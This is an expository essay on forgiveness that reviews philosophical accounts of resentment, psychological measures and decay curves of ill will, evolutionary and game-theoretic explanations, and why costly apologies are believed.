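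**An apology can end the threat.** Hieronymi describes resentment as a protest against a past action that is still a threat, so she thinks Martin can change part of Ruth's reason for resenting him. Actions, unlike accidents, reveal what people think of others. By taking Ruth's work, Martin implied that treating her this way was acceptable. That implication stands until he disowns what he did or something else marks it as wrong, and Ruth's resentment is a way of contesting it. Her resentment therefore depends on believing not only that he wronged her but also that the act still threatens her. If Martin sincerely apologises, he takes back what he implied, and the second belief is no longer true. Ruth can still think that he wronged her, but she no longer has a reason to protest.

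A later event can change the meaning of an earlier one. Hieronymi gives the example of wedding vows, which come to mean something quite different to a person whose spouse has left, even if the spouse was sincere when making them.

Her account also explains why understanding an offender may not be enough for forgiveness. A woman may know exactly why her husband was unfaithful and feel sorry for him as his life falls apart, yet stay angry because he denies he did anything wrong. David Novitz held that lasting compassion can eliminate resentment. Hieronymi replies that it may only hide resentment, as the joy of winning at tennis might. This is also a problem for the idea that emotional forgiveness means replacing bitterness with compassion, since a victim can feel both.

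Aurel Kolnai objected to accounts of this kind. If the offender's repentance has already put things right, he argued, the victim seems to have nothing left to do except notice it. Hieronymi answers that Martin cannot cancel the meaning of his act by himself, because that meaning depends partly on how other people see the act. Ruth has to accept his change of heart and bear whatever damage he can't repair, such as a promotion that has gone to someone else.

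The dead father is a harder case because he can't apologise. Hieronymi suggests that his daughter might still forgive him if the people around her acknowledged that he had wronged her and treated her as someone who deserved better. Hieronymi offers this only as a sketch, and considers whether some victims should stay angry without letting the anger consume them. Her whole account assumes that another person's disregard really is threatening. Hampton and Anne Minas seem to think that only a weak person would feel threatened by it. Hieronymi says that caring about people means caring what they think of us, which is plausible for a friend or colleague but less so for a stranger.

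**Forgiveness may be a gift.** On another view, forgiveness is Ruth's to give or withhold, so she doesn't need a reason that calls for it. In Worthington's programme, which takes this approach, people recall being forgiven and try to offer the same to an offender who doesn't deserve it. Cheshire Calhoun argues that forgiveness must be elective, so that a victim can refuse without being irrational. This fits the common thought that Martin may ask for forgiveness but can't demand it, and it allows the daughter to forgive her father without waiting for anyone's apology.

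Forgiveness given as a gift, with no reason behind it, is hard to tell apart from ceasing to care. If Ruth's view of the theft hasn't changed, she may have given up on Martin or on herself. On Hieronymi's account, forgiveness can still be partly a gift. Martin can reasonably ask Ruth to believe that he is sorry, but he is "hardly in a position" to ask her to absorb the damage he caused. This seems a better version of the gift view, because the apology gives Ruth a reason to stop protesting, and she is generous in accepting the loss that remains.

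**Anger may stay justified forever.** In a *Boston Review* debate introduced by the magazine's editors, Cohen and Chasman, the philosopher Agnes Callard argued that no apology or redress erases the original injury, so the reason for anger lasts. Stone (2020), a critic of her argument, illustrates it with a theft. The thief apologises, makes restitution and promises never to steal again, but it is still true that he stole and ought not to have, and those facts were the victim's reasons for being angry. Callard accepts, as Cameron and Spring note, that a victim may decide to set the anger aside, but she holds that a victim who stays angry still has a reason to.

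Stone remarks that anyone who discovers a new rationalisation for bearing grudges should keep it to themselves, which may be good advice but doesn't show that Callard's argument is wrong. Barbara Herman challenges the argument more directly. If she finds rot in her window frame, she is upset until someone repairs it, and it would make no sense to stay upset forever just because the rot will always have happened. So the permanence of the past can't be enough to justify a permanent grudge. Callard also needs to show that apology and redress do nothing to lessen a wrong, and Herman thinks they can lessen it. The theft will always have taken place on Monday, but redress can undo the change in possession, and the victim can help decide what happens next. Herman also asks whether Callard would say the same about shame, which would bind us forever to our own mistakes.

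A loan shows where the argument is weakest. It will always be true that Martin borrowed fifty pounds from Ruth, but once he has repaid her, this fact no longer gives her a claim on him. So a fact can remain true after it stops being a reason. Callard would need to explain why wrongs are different. They may be, since nobody can undo the experience of having been wronged, but the permanence of the past alone doesn't establish it. When the offender has neither apologised nor made amends, Hieronymi and Callard can agree that the victim's resentment is justified.

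### How psychologists measure forgiveness

Psychologists mostly measure forgiveness by asking victims about their motives. In their 2010 study, McCullough and colleagues used an 18-item questionnaire, the Transgression-Related Interpersonal Motivations Inventory (TRIM). Seven items cover avoidance ("I live as if he or she doesn't exist"), five cover revenge ("I'll make him/her pay") and six cover benevolence, such as having goodwill despite the hurt. People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers reversed the benevolence ratings and combined all 18 items into one score, so a higher score means less forgiveness.

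Simply adding up the ratings would treat every item as equally telling, but it takes much more ill will to wish an offender harm than to distrust one. The researchers therefore used a Rasch model, which estimates how unforgiving a person is and how hard each item is to agree with on the same scale. For a yes-or-no item, the probability of agreeing is

p = e^(a − d) ÷ (1 + e^(a − d))

where a is how unforgiving the person is and d is the difficulty of the item. Someone whose a equals d has a 50% chance of agreeing, and someone one unit higher has a 73% chance. The items that were hardest to agree with were all about revenge. "I don't trust him/her" was among the easiest.

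These scales follow the psychological definition of forgiveness closely but not the philosophical one. They measure what victims want, not whether they still think the offender did wrong, so someone who has excused or condoned the act can score as highly forgiving. The man who forgives his brother but won't lend him money again would score as less forgiving because of his distrust. The avoidance items make little sense when the offender is dead. Because the answers are self-reported, people can claim more goodwill than they have.

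A single score also can't show that anyone has changed, so researchers need repeated measurements. McCullough, Fincham and Tsang, in *Forgiveness, Forbearance, and Time* (2003), distinguish between forbearance (having little ill will from the start), a lasting decline in ill will, and a temporary dip. If two people have the same low score after a month, one may have forgiven while the other was never very resentful.

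### How forgiveness changes with time

The 2010 paper reports two studies of students who had recently been hurt, mostly by romantic partners or friends. The first combined three earlier data sets, which had 372 participants in total. Some answered the questionnaire daily for three weeks, and others answered it about every two weeks. In the second, 125 students answered up to 21 daily questionnaires, and 62 of them answered again about three months later.

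In both studies, ill will fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The researchers compared several simple curves and chose a logarithmic one. For the typical person in the first study, it was

score = 60.93 − 4.49 × ln(days since the offence)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ten points equal one unit in the Rasch formula. The second study gave almost the same curve, with 59.05 and 4.26 in place of those numbers. The formulas give these scores:

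| Days since the offence | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9 | 59.1 |
| 7 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| 30 | 45.7 | 44.6 |
| 91 | 40.7 | 39.8 |
| 365 | 34.4 | 33.9 |

In the first study, the typical score fell by about 20 points over three months, so the odds of giving one answer rather than the next milder one, such as "strongly agree" rather than "agree" to a hostile statement, fell by a factor of 7.6. In the second study, these odds fell by a factor of 6.8. On a logarithmic curve, the score drops by the same amount, here about three points, whenever the time since the offence doubles, so a second drop of 20 points would take about 23 years.

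If this is right, an old resentment fades more slowly than an equally strong new one. McCullough and colleagues say that many clinicians had told them the opposite, that forgiving is slow at first and becomes easier once people have some perspective. The researchers suggest that as ill will decays, whatever remains of it may harden, perhaps because people keep going over the offence, but they did not test this. In an earlier experiment, Wohl and McGrath made an offence seem longer ago by altering the ends of a timeline, and people reported more forgiveness. So forgiveness may depend on how long ago an offence feels as well as how long ago it happened.

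The shape of the curve is less certain than the formula suggests. A quadratic curve, which falls and then rises, fitted the data better in both studies. The researchers rejected it because it implies that people eventually become endlessly unforgiving, and they attributed its good fit to the frequent questionnaires in the first weeks. That is reasonable, but the 23-year figure extrapolates from studies that followed nobody for even six months. The first few days of the curve are also partly guesswork. The curve puts half of the three-month drop in the first ten days, but participants in the second study first answered, on average, almost 11 days after the offence.

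People also differed widely. In the first study, the standard deviation of the individual rates of change was 7.68, larger than the average rate. Among people whose curves the researchers could estimate individually, only about 6% became clearly less forgiving, but some of the others hardly changed. A falling score doesn't necessarily mean that goodwill has returned. In the 2003 studies, with 73 and 89 participants, revenge and avoidance generally declined but benevolence did not rise on average, so with time, many people may come closer to indifference than to forgiveness.

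Any test of an apology or other repair has to allow for this decline. If Ruth resents Martin less two months after he apologises, she might have resented him less even without the apology. For someone who enters a test a week after the offence, the first study's curve predicts a further drop of 11.5 points by three months, which cuts the odds of a more hostile answer to about a third of what they were. Resentment has to fall by more than that to show that the repair helped, preferably in a comparison with similar victims who did not receive it.

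The curve reflects more than the passage of time. Some offenders apologised or made amends, and the researchers could not control for what happened between the two people later. Later apologies would make time look more effective than it is, and new quarrels would make it look less effective. In the first study, victims forgave faster when the offender had made more effort to apologise and make amends. In the second, this link was not statistically significant, but people who still saw value in the relationship forgave more. Participants rated their hurt at about 4 and 5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, but they were describing insults, neglect and infidelity, and the researchers don't know whether victims of violence or persecution would follow the same curve.

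## Relationship value and exploitation risk as causes of forgiveness

Ill will fades at very different rates, even towards people who have done similar things. According to McCullough and colleagues, whose 2013 article sets out the leading explanation, much depends on two estimates that the victim makes. Relationship value is how much the victim expects to gain from future dealings with the offender. Exploitation risk is how likely the victim thinks it is that the offender will do harm again. The argument that forgiveness evolved to follow these estimates has four steps:

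1. Retaliation deterred people from harming the avenger again, so natural selection favoured a motive for revenge.
2. Revenge can also turn a friend into an enemy, and the avenger then loses whatever that person would have provided in future.
3. This loss is greatest when the offender is a valuable partner, and revenge prevents least when the offender is unlikely to do harm again.
4. Selection therefore favoured a second system, which holds revenge back and encourages friendly behaviour when the offender is valuable and seems unlikely to reoffend.

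The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries with the article, and some of them bear on the second step. Michael Potegal describes the Waorani of Ecuador and the Gebusi of New Guinea, among whom cycles of revenge killing were so deadly that both groups may have been heading for extinction before outsiders intervened. This is good evidence that revenge is harmful, but it also shows that whatever holds revenge back can fail badly. Vladimir Konečni points to laboratory experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which people could retaliate against someone who had insulted them. Retaliating calmed them and made them less angry, but they still disliked the other person as much as people in the control groups did, so something other than revenge would have to restore the liking.

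But revenge doesn't always destroy a relationship. The anthropologist Stephen Beckerman draws on Raymond Verdier's studies, which distinguish three degrees of social distance. Families and clans forbid violent revenge among their own members. Clans or tribes that intermarry often have detailed rules about who may take revenge, on whom and how severely, and peaceful relations resume once the injuries balance. Revenge against strangers has no limits. The account would predict the ban within families. But between groups that intermarry, revenge restores peace, so the second step seems to hold mainly for revenge that no shared rule limits.

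McCullough and colleagues treat forgiveness as one of at least four responses open to a victim. If Martin had only borrowed one chart, Ruth might simply accept it, because objecting would be more trouble than the chart was worth. She could also take revenge, avoid him or forgive him. Avoidance makes most sense when revenge would have little effect and she has little left to gain from him. If she forgives him, she lets him know that he hurt her and that they can still work well together as long as he doesn't do it again. She might also remind him of favours she has done him. The aim is to make him care more about her welfare, even when she can't find out what he does.

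### An illustrative rule

A simple rule shows how the two estimates could work together. It is only an illustration, and McCullough and colleagues don't propose it. Suppose Ruth expects N more dealings with Martin. Each brings her a benefit b, and each carries a chance r that he will do her a new harm, which costs her h. The relationship is then worth

N(b − rh)

Let b be 3 and h be 10. The relationship breaks even when r equals b/h, or 0.3.

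| Chance of new harm (r) | Worth of 20 dealings | Worth of 40 dealings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +40 | +80 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −20 | −40 |

More dealings with Martin make the relationship more valuable only if the risk is below 0.3. Above that, they give him more chances to hurt her. A long future together should therefore encourage forgiveness when the offender seems safe and discourage it when he doesn't, so researchers who measure only one of the two estimates could easily miss its effect.

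The original theft doesn't appear in the rule. Ruth has lost that month of work whatever she does next, so the theft matters only as evidence of how Martin will behave in future. The philosophical debate about forgiveness is very different, because there the past wrong is the whole reason for resentment.

Even when a relationship is worth keeping, Ruth may do better to take revenge than to forgive, because revenge might improve the relationship. Suppose revenge would reduce her payoff by 2, lower the exploitation risk to 0.05 and have a 30% chance of ending the relationship. It would then be worth 0.7 × 20 × (3 − 0.5) − 2, or 33. If the risk without revenge is 0.1, forgiving is worth 40 and is the better choice. If the risk is 0.25, forgiving is worth only 10, so revenge is better. With these numbers, Ruth should forgive only if the risk without revenge is below 0.135.

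In the second case, doubling the number of dealings makes forgiveness less attractive relative to revenge. At a risk of 0.25, forgiving is then worth 20 and revenge 68. McCullough and colleagues accept that relationship value can also favor revenge. They write that when two people will meet many times, a judicious act of revenge may be worthwhile because it deters many future harms. This is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, since a close relationship could explain either forgiveness or revenge. To make a firm prediction, researchers would need to know how much revenge would reduce the risk and how likely it would be to end the relationship.

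### Why forgiving can pay without any feeling

Game theorists have shown that forgiving can be a good policy even for players with no emotions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players decide in each round whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

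Tit for tat is a well-known strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two players using it cooperate indefinitely unless one makes a mistake. Suppose Martin defects once by accident. In the next round, Ruth copies his defection while he copies her earlier cooperation. In the round after that, he defects and she cooperates. They keep taking turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they could have had.

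Further mistakes can restore cooperation or make things worse. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both will defect and get 1 point each in every later round until another mistake occurs. If accidental cooperation is as likely as accidental defection, the pair spends a quarter of a long game in each of the four possible combinations of moves. Each player then averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4, or 2.25 points per round, the same as if both had chosen by tossing a coin. This is true however rare the mistakes are, provided the game lasts long enough.

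Generous tit for tat avoids this by sometimes cooperating after the other player has defected. Call the probability of doing so q. A higher q ends a run of reprisals sooner, but if it is too high, the other player can profit from defecting on purpose. Suppose Ruth plays generously and Martin considers defecting once before going back to cooperation:

- In the round when he defects, he gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2.
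- In the next round, Ruth retaliates with probability 1 − q, and he then gets 0 instead of 3. His expected loss is 3(1 − q).
- After that, she cooperates again, because he has.

A single defection gains Martin nothing if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most one third. Martin could also defect in every round. He would get 5 points when Ruth forgave him and 1 when she didn't, an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than the 3 points he gets from cooperating as long as q is at most one half. The first limit is stricter, so Ruth can forgive one defection in three without letting Martin gain by exploiting her. If both play this way and make no further mistakes, an accidental defection will lead to two reprisals on average before they cooperate again.

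The limit depends on how much the players gain from cooperating. If mutual cooperation brought 4 points instead of 3, defecting once would gain Martin only 1 point and put 4 at risk, and q could be as high as three quarters. So players can be more forgiving when their relationship is more productive, which is close to what McCullough and colleagues say about relationship value. Their reason is slightly different, because they say Ruth would forgive when she has more to lose herself, whereas in the game she can be more generous because Martin has more to lose.

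Another strategy, contrite tit for tat, relies more on the offender to restore cooperation. A player who has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn, so the quarrel ends there. This works only if players can tell whose mistake started it.

These results show that forgiving can benefit the forgiver, but they don't show that people evolved a system for it. A generous player forgives at random and treats a reliable partner just like an unreliable one. If McCullough and colleagues are right, people forgive selectively and do better as a result.

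### Does relationship value cause forgiveness?

A good deal of evidence indicates that people forgive valuable partners more. Billingsley, Burnette and McCullough conclude in a review that perceived relationship value consistently predicts forgiveness, largely regardless of how the studies differ. In the diary study of 125 students, the link between forgiveness and thoughts such as "the things I still like about our relationship" held when the researchers controlled for how close and committed the victims felt, how painful and deliberate the offence was, and whether the offender had apologised or made amends.

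The direction of causation is less clear. A student who is already forgiving her friend will probably find it easier to think about what she likes about him. So forgiveness could raise perceived relationship value as well as result from it, and controlling for closeness or apologies doesn't rule this out.

Experiments could settle whether relationship value causes forgiveness if they changed how much victims valued the relationship and then measured forgiveness. Karremans and Aarts came fairly close in 2007. People exposed to the names of others they were close to said they were more inclined to forgive a range of offences, and they deliberated less about whether forgiveness was appropriate. But a familiar name brings back affection and habit as well as expected benefits, and the offences were hypothetical.

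The best-known experiment is by Finkel, Rusbult, Kumashiro and Hannon (2002), who tried to change people's commitment to a romantic partner. They had 89 students answer a few questions in writing. Some answered questions that drew attention to commitment, for example by describing two ways their life had become linked to their partner's. Others described ways they were independent of their partner. The students then read about 12 imagined betrayals, such as the partner forgetting their birthday or kissing someone else at a party, and rated how likely they were to react in various ways. Those who had written about commitment were less likely to say they would retaliate, threaten to leave or give their partner the cold shoulder. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they were no more likely to say they would respond constructively, for instance by talking the problem over calmly.

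Cheung, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this experiment at 16 laboratories in five countries with 2,284 participants. Finkel supplied the original materials and checked the procedure. The writing task had little effect on how people said they would respond to the betrayals.

It also had no detectable effect on commitment. Participants filled in a seven-item commitment questionnaire after rating the betrayals, and those who had written about commitment scored no higher than the others. Because the laboratories failed to raise commitment, they couldn't test whether it causes forgiveness. FORRT's *Dealing with betrayal in close relationships*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, accurately lists the outcome as "failed", but this isn't evidence that commitment has no effect on forgiveness.

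Five short written answers are probably too weak to change how committed students are to someone they have been dating for months. Even if the task did raise commitment for a few minutes and the effect wore off before anyone measured it, that wouldn't support the original finding, because participants rated the betrayals straight after the writing task, when the effect should have been strongest. Finkel said in Medical Xpress' *Effect of commitment on forgiveness investigated in large-scale replication project* (2016) that the failure of the manipulation surprised him and that the project had left "major unanswered questions".

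The replication removes important support. As Cheung and colleagues point out, the 2002 study was the only experimental evidence that changing someone's commitment changes how forgiving they are. The 2013 account also cited it, among studies showing that people forgive partners they feel close and committed to. Commitment is also only a rough proxy for relationship value, since people may feel committed to a partner from whom they expect little, perhaps because they have children together.

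A better test would change what the victim really stands to gain, as Cords and Thurnheer did when they trained macaques to feed in pairs. A researcher could have pairs of people fall out over one task, then tell some pairs that they will need each other for a well-paid second task. McCullough and colleagues make two further predictions that researchers could test outside the laboratory. People with few friends should forgive more readily because each friend is harder to replace, and forgiveness should be rarer in places where relationships don't last long. In 2013, McCullough and colleagues knew of no data on the second prediction.

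### The weaker evidence on exploitation risk

Exploitation risk depends on both what the offender intends to do and what they can do. McCullough and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a valued friend has harmed you in private and can convince you that it will never happen again. Revenge would then deter nobody, because the friend needs no deterring and nobody else will draw conclusions from how you respond.

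Much of their evidence concerns intentions. People more readily forgive an offence that was unintentional or unavoidable, or whose bad effects the offender could not foresee, and such offences reveal little about what the offender will do next. This fits the account, but a simpler explanation is that victims who seem forgiving in these studies may partly be excusing the offender, because someone who did harm by accident has done less wrong. Other evidence comes from studies of apologies, but an apology can change much besides the perceived risk.

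A more informative test would compare an offender who no longer wants to do harm with one who no longer can. If risk alone matters, a thief who has lost the use of his hands should be about as easy to forgive as one who has reformed. McCullough and colleagues suggest that peacemaking rituals in which fighters surrender their weapons reassure the other side, but surrendering a weapon shows a willingness to stop fighting as well as removing a means of doing it. Many people would probably still resent the disabled thief if he showed no remorse, even though they had nothing more to fear from him. If so, victims care what the offender thinks of them as well as what he might do, as Hieronymi's view of resentment as a protest would suggest.

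Some research on punishment also suggests that people respond less to future risk than the account implies. Kieran O'Connor and Gabrielle Adams cite studies in which people chose punishments according to how outraged they were, and paid little attention to whether the punishment would keep the offender from doing more harm. Supporters of the death penalty still supported it when researchers showed them evidence that it did not deter crime. Most of these people were judging crimes against strangers, so they had no relationship to protect, and their outrage may have reflected a judgement about what the criminal was likely to do. But the findings make it unsafe to assume that victims estimate risk just because it would be sensible to do so.

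Rongjun Yu describes an experiment in which pairs of strangers won or lost money together, and a computer program decided how much each got. Participants could then pay ten pence to raise or lower their partner's payoff by fifty pence. Some paid to reduce the payoff of a partner who had done better than they had. Because the computer had set the payoffs, the partner had shown no ill intent, and participants had no evidence from the outcome about how the partner would treat them in future.

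In their reply, McCullough and colleagues say that Yu confuses the immediate cause of revenge with the reason it evolved. That is a fair general point, but it doesn't explain why harm that carries no information about risk would provoke anyone. A better answer is that participants probably weren't taking revenge. They also paid to raise the payoffs of partners who had ended up with less, so they may have wanted equality more than revenge.

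Burnette and colleagues (2012) derived more specific predictions from the idea that people calculate relationship value and exploitation risk. A victim deciding whether to forgive should be willing to pay more for information about these two things than for other facts about the offender. Such information should hold the victim's attention, and the victim should automatically check whether the offender is lying. The offender's past behaviour towards the victim should also count for more than their behaviour towards others. If Ruth wants to know whether Martin will steal from her again, she should care more about how he has treated her over the years than about his reputation in another department. These predictions are useful because someone merely excusing an accident would have no special reason to look for signs of deception.

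### An evolved system or several ordinary abilities?

Even if relationship value and exploitation risk affect forgiveness, people may not have an evolved system for calculating them. Colin Holbrook, Daniel Fessler and Matthew Gervais think that anger evolved to deter harm but see no need for separate systems for revenge and forgiveness. People can already take someone else's perspective, predict what will happen and weigh pros and cons. Affection for friends and fear of stronger opponents can also restrain anger.

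McCullough and colleagues reply that this list is too general to predict anything. Someone who can predict the future and weigh downsides could react to an insult in many ways, so the list doesn't explain why people get angry rather than happy. If several general abilities reliably combine to produce useful revenge, something has to explain why they combine that way. This is a reasonable answer about revenge, but Holbrook and colleagues already accept that anger evolved to deter. The reply is less convincing about forgiveness, because ordinary affection would explain fairly well why people forgive their friends.

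Filippo Aureli and Colleen Schaffner, who study conflict in animals, also prefer a simpler explanation. Each good or bad experience with a companion leaves an emotional trace, and the sum of these traces can serve as an estimate without any calculation about the future. McCullough and colleagues reply that emotions are themselves a kind of computation. By this they mean only that the brain takes in and processes information, so the two sides hardly disagree.

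A sudden change in the future value of a relationship might help us tell the explanations apart. If Ruth learns that she will need Martin's help for the next two years, a system that estimates future gains should make her more forgiving at once. Feelings built up from past dealings should change only as she and Martin have good experiences together. The macaque experiment doesn't distinguish between the two, because the monkeys learned that they needed each other by spending many peaceful sessions side by side.

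Andrew Dellis and David Spurrett suggest that one general tendency to return good for good and harm for harm could replace both systems. They would find the case for separate systems more persuasive if there were patients whose brain damage had removed the ability to answer harm but not the ability to return favours. McCullough and colleagues accept that such cases would help but think that behaviour can also show what a system is for. Dellis and Spurrett raise a harder problem from animal research. Monkeys that have lost a fight sometimes attack a third, lower-ranking monkey. Afterwards, they show less stress and suffer fewer new attacks from the original aggressor, just as they do after reconciling. If attacking a bystander brings the same benefits, those benefits are not good evidence that reconciliation exists to repair relationships. McCullough and colleagues don't address this point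 in their reply.

The economist Don Ross thinks an explanation of forgiveness should begin with the group rather than with two people. Much revenge takes the form of gossip, and a group benefits from having an accepted way for a member with a damaged reputation to return to normal life. Ross regards forgiveness as an institution that evolved culturally to provide this. Saying "I forgive you" is partly a promise to stop spreading the blame. This explains why people treat forgiveness as a solemn public act, which the 2013 account largely leaves out. It doesn't explain the gradual loss of ill will that diary studies record in people who may never have announced that they had forgiven anyone. Both accounts could be true if public customs build on a private change that would happen without them.

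Herbert Gintis disputes the first step of the argument. People take revenge even when nobody will know and they will never meet the offender again. Gintis argues that such revenge isn't merely a misfire, because people are quite good at recognising when their reputation is at stake, hunter-gatherers often act in secret, for example by hiding a kill, and ancient groups mixed and traded widely. He concludes that revenge is often a moral response to someone wronging them or breaking the community's rules.

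McCullough and colleagues answer with the example of Colorado's yellow-bellied marmots. Farmers and ranchers had eradicated the local wolves by the 1930s, yet the marmots still stop feeding and hide when they see a life-sized picture of a wolf. So an evolved response can long outlast the conditions that made it useful. The example doesn't show that human revenge is a misfire of this kind. For that, we would need to know how often our ancestors dealt with people they would not meet again, and the evidence about this is indirect.

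### Self-control and mistaken estimates

A victim may value a relationship and still be unable to resist retaliating. Johan Karremans and Reine van der Wal report that 11- and 12-year-olds forgave their friends more than they forgave other classmates, but that those with poor self-control showed essentially no such difference. They found a similar pattern in older adolescents. In their view, the first impulse after an offence is often to retaliate, and valuing the offender gives people a reason to suppress this impulse but not the ability.

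McCullough and colleagues suggest that impulsive people may give less weight to the future. Revenge can bring benefits quickly, while those of a repaired friendship arrive over months or years. In the illustrative rule, suppose each dealing counts for only 80% as much as the one before. Twenty future dealings then count for about as much as five at full weight, and at a risk of 0.1, the relationship is worth about 10 instead of 40. An immediate gain of 15 from revenge would then outweigh it. So a person with excellent control over their behaviour could still choose revenge.

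These two explanations suggest different remedies. A delay before responding should help if the problem is a lack of restraint, but it may change nothing if the person cares little about the future. Daniel Balliet and Tila Pronk point out that restraint doesn't always mean less revenge. In experiments they cite, self-control was associated with less revenge only among people who cared relatively little about others. People who cared more could become more vengeful once they had time to think, perhaps because they had expected others to be as considerate as they were.

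Victims can also get the estimates wrong. Sara Konrath and Irene Cheung point out that victims tend to see an offence as having lasting consequences, while offenders see an isolated incident. A response that seems proportionate to the victim may therefore look excessive to the offender, who then feels like a victim too and retaliates. Each can sincerely believe that the other started it. The generous strategy can break this cycle without the two having to agree on who did.

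How much Ruth loses by misjudging the risk of exploitation depends on whether she overestimates or underestimates it. If the real risk is 0.1 and she puts it at 0.4, she gives up a relationship worth 40. If the real risk is 0.4 and she puts it at 0.1, she stays in one that will leave her 20 worse off. She therefore loses twice as much through unwarranted suspicion as through unwarranted trust, but a larger harm or fewer future benefits could reverse this. Pat Barclay argues that selection should have biased people towards whichever error harmed their ancestors less. This would favour too much revenge where exploitation was common and too much forgiveness where long-term cooperation mattered more.

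Some people may make the same error repeatedly. Konrath and Cheung suggest that narcissists expect too much consideration from everyone and so keep finding new offences. McCullough and colleagues reply that the narcissists' system for revenge and forgiveness may be working normally, but on unusual expectations. This distinction is fair, and it implies that someone could have a sound capacity to forgive but rarely use it.

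Aaron Sell describes people whom a victim might never forgive, even if the victim estimated everything correctly. He distinguishes anger, which aims to make the other person treat you better, from hatred, which aims to weaken or remove someone whose existence is bad for you. A rival for your job may respect you and have done you no wrong, but you lose as long as he does well. In the illustrative rule, b would be negative, and no reduction in risk could make the relationship worth keeping. Sell therefore predicts that apologies will do little to reduce hatred. The hater may even enjoy them as a sign that the other person is suffering.

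### Would pretending to forgive work better?

Mark McCoy and Todd Shackelford doubt that genuine forgiveness would have evolved. They argue that the victim's loss is certain, while the benefits of forgiving are only probable, and the offender may exploit the victim again. A victim who only pretended to forgive could enjoy the benefits of the relationship, watch the offender and take revenge when the offender least expected it. Their example is the television gangster Tony Soprano, who stays on good terms with a friend he suspects of informing until he is sure, then invites him onto a boat and kills him.

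The first part of this argument is mistaken. The victim has suffered the original loss whether or not they forgive, so it can't count against forgiving. Only future gains and losses matter, and these are uncertain whatever the victim does.

A more serious objection is that pretending to forgive has advantages over forgiving. McCullough and colleagues reply that genuine forgiveness doesn't leave victims defenceless, because they still remember the offence and can retaliate if the offender harms them again. They also argue that if every sign of forgiveness were false, people would learn to ignore such signs, and faking them would gain nothing. This shows that some forgiveness must be genuine, but not how much, since pretence could still succeed if it stayed fairly rare.

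On this account, someone who has forgiven and someone who is only pretending may behave identically for years, since both cooperate and both would respond to a new offence. They differ in what they would do about the old one. If Martin behaves well from now on and Ruth gets a safe opportunity to ruin him, she would take it if she has only been pretending, but not if she has forgiven him.

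## Apology and why mere words can work

Offenders can pretend as easily as victims can. Martin could take ten seconds to tell Ruth he is sorry while planning to take her next analysis. Victims nevertheless tend to forgive offenders who apologise, and it isn't obvious why they should believe the apology.

### What counts as an apology

In a full apology, the offender admits the act, accepts the blame, expresses regret, promises to behave differently and offers to put things right. Martin would give one if he told Ruth that he had presented her analysis as his own, that it was entirely his fault, that he regretted it and wouldn't do it again, and that he would tell the manager the truth that afternoon. Most apologies are shorter, and the offer to put things right may be the worst part to leave out. *Walk the Talk* (Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Jeter and Brannon in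 which a promise to "make it up" to the victim predicted forgiving behaviour better than six other kinds of statement, including "I feel bad" and "I was wrong".

People who have done harm can also account for it without apologizing. *An Explanation of Apology Acceptance Based on Lay Peoples’ Insights* (Strickland, Martin and colleagues, 2018) lists denial, justification and excuse. Martin would be justifying himself if he admitted using Ruth's work but said he was right to, because she would have missed the deadline. He would be making an excuse if he agreed that the outcome was bad but said that the manager's assistant had deleted her name. If he said he was sorry that she didn't get the promotion, he would only be expressing sympathy, as any colleague might. The justification suggests that Martin would do it again, while the excuse, if it is true, means that Ruth has nothing to forgive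 him for.

Accepting an apology isn't the same as forgiving. Strickland and colleagues interviewed 15 Australians about an apology they had received, and 11 of the 13 who compared the two said they differed. One interviewee had accepted a woman's apology for how she behaved on a particular day but took much longer to forgive her. Strickland's group also reviewed 17 published studies of accepting apologies, five of which treated acceptance and forgiveness as the same thing.

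### Why a victim might believe it

People sometimes apologise for reasons that have nothing to do with remorse. *Why did I say sorry?* identifies four motives for apologising at work: self-blame, valuing the relationship, personal expedience and fear of sanctions. An offender with either of the last two motives could apologise without intending to change. Lacey and Pickard regard being deceived in this way as the biggest risk of forgiving.

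If a plain "sorry" reliably brought forgiveness, offenders who meant to repeat the offence would say it as readily as anyone else, and victims would learn to ignore it. In 2009, Ohtsubo and Watanabe proposed that victims can believe an apology when the offender gives something up to make it. Suppose Ruth will go on helping Martin if his apology convinces her. Her help is worth 10 to him if he values working with her, but only 3 if he just wants one more favour. The table shows what he gains by apologising, depending on how much he gives up to do so.

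| Cost of the apology | If Martin values the relationship | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +3 |
| 5 | +5 | −2 |
| 12 | −2 | −9 |

1. When the apology is free, Martin gains from it whether or not he values the relationship. He would apologise in either case, so Ruth learns nothing. If she thought there was an even chance that he cared, she should still think so.
2. At a cost of 5, he gains only if he values the relationship.
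3. So if he pays 5 to apologise, Ruth can conclude that he does value it.
4. If he values it, he has a reason to pay, because paying is what convinces her.

Any sacrifice between 3 and 10 would work. Above 10, Martin wouldn't apologise even if he cared, so a bigger sacrifice doesn't always make a better apology. Ruth also doesn't have to receive the money or effort herself. If Martin gives up a holiday to correct the record, she learns how much he is willing to lose even though she gets no holiday.

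Martin's apology shows that he wants to keep working with Ruth, but not why. If he expected to gain 8 by stealing another analysis, he would willingly give up 5 for the chance. To reassure Ruth that he won't steal again, he would have to give up more by apologizing than he would gain from the next theft.

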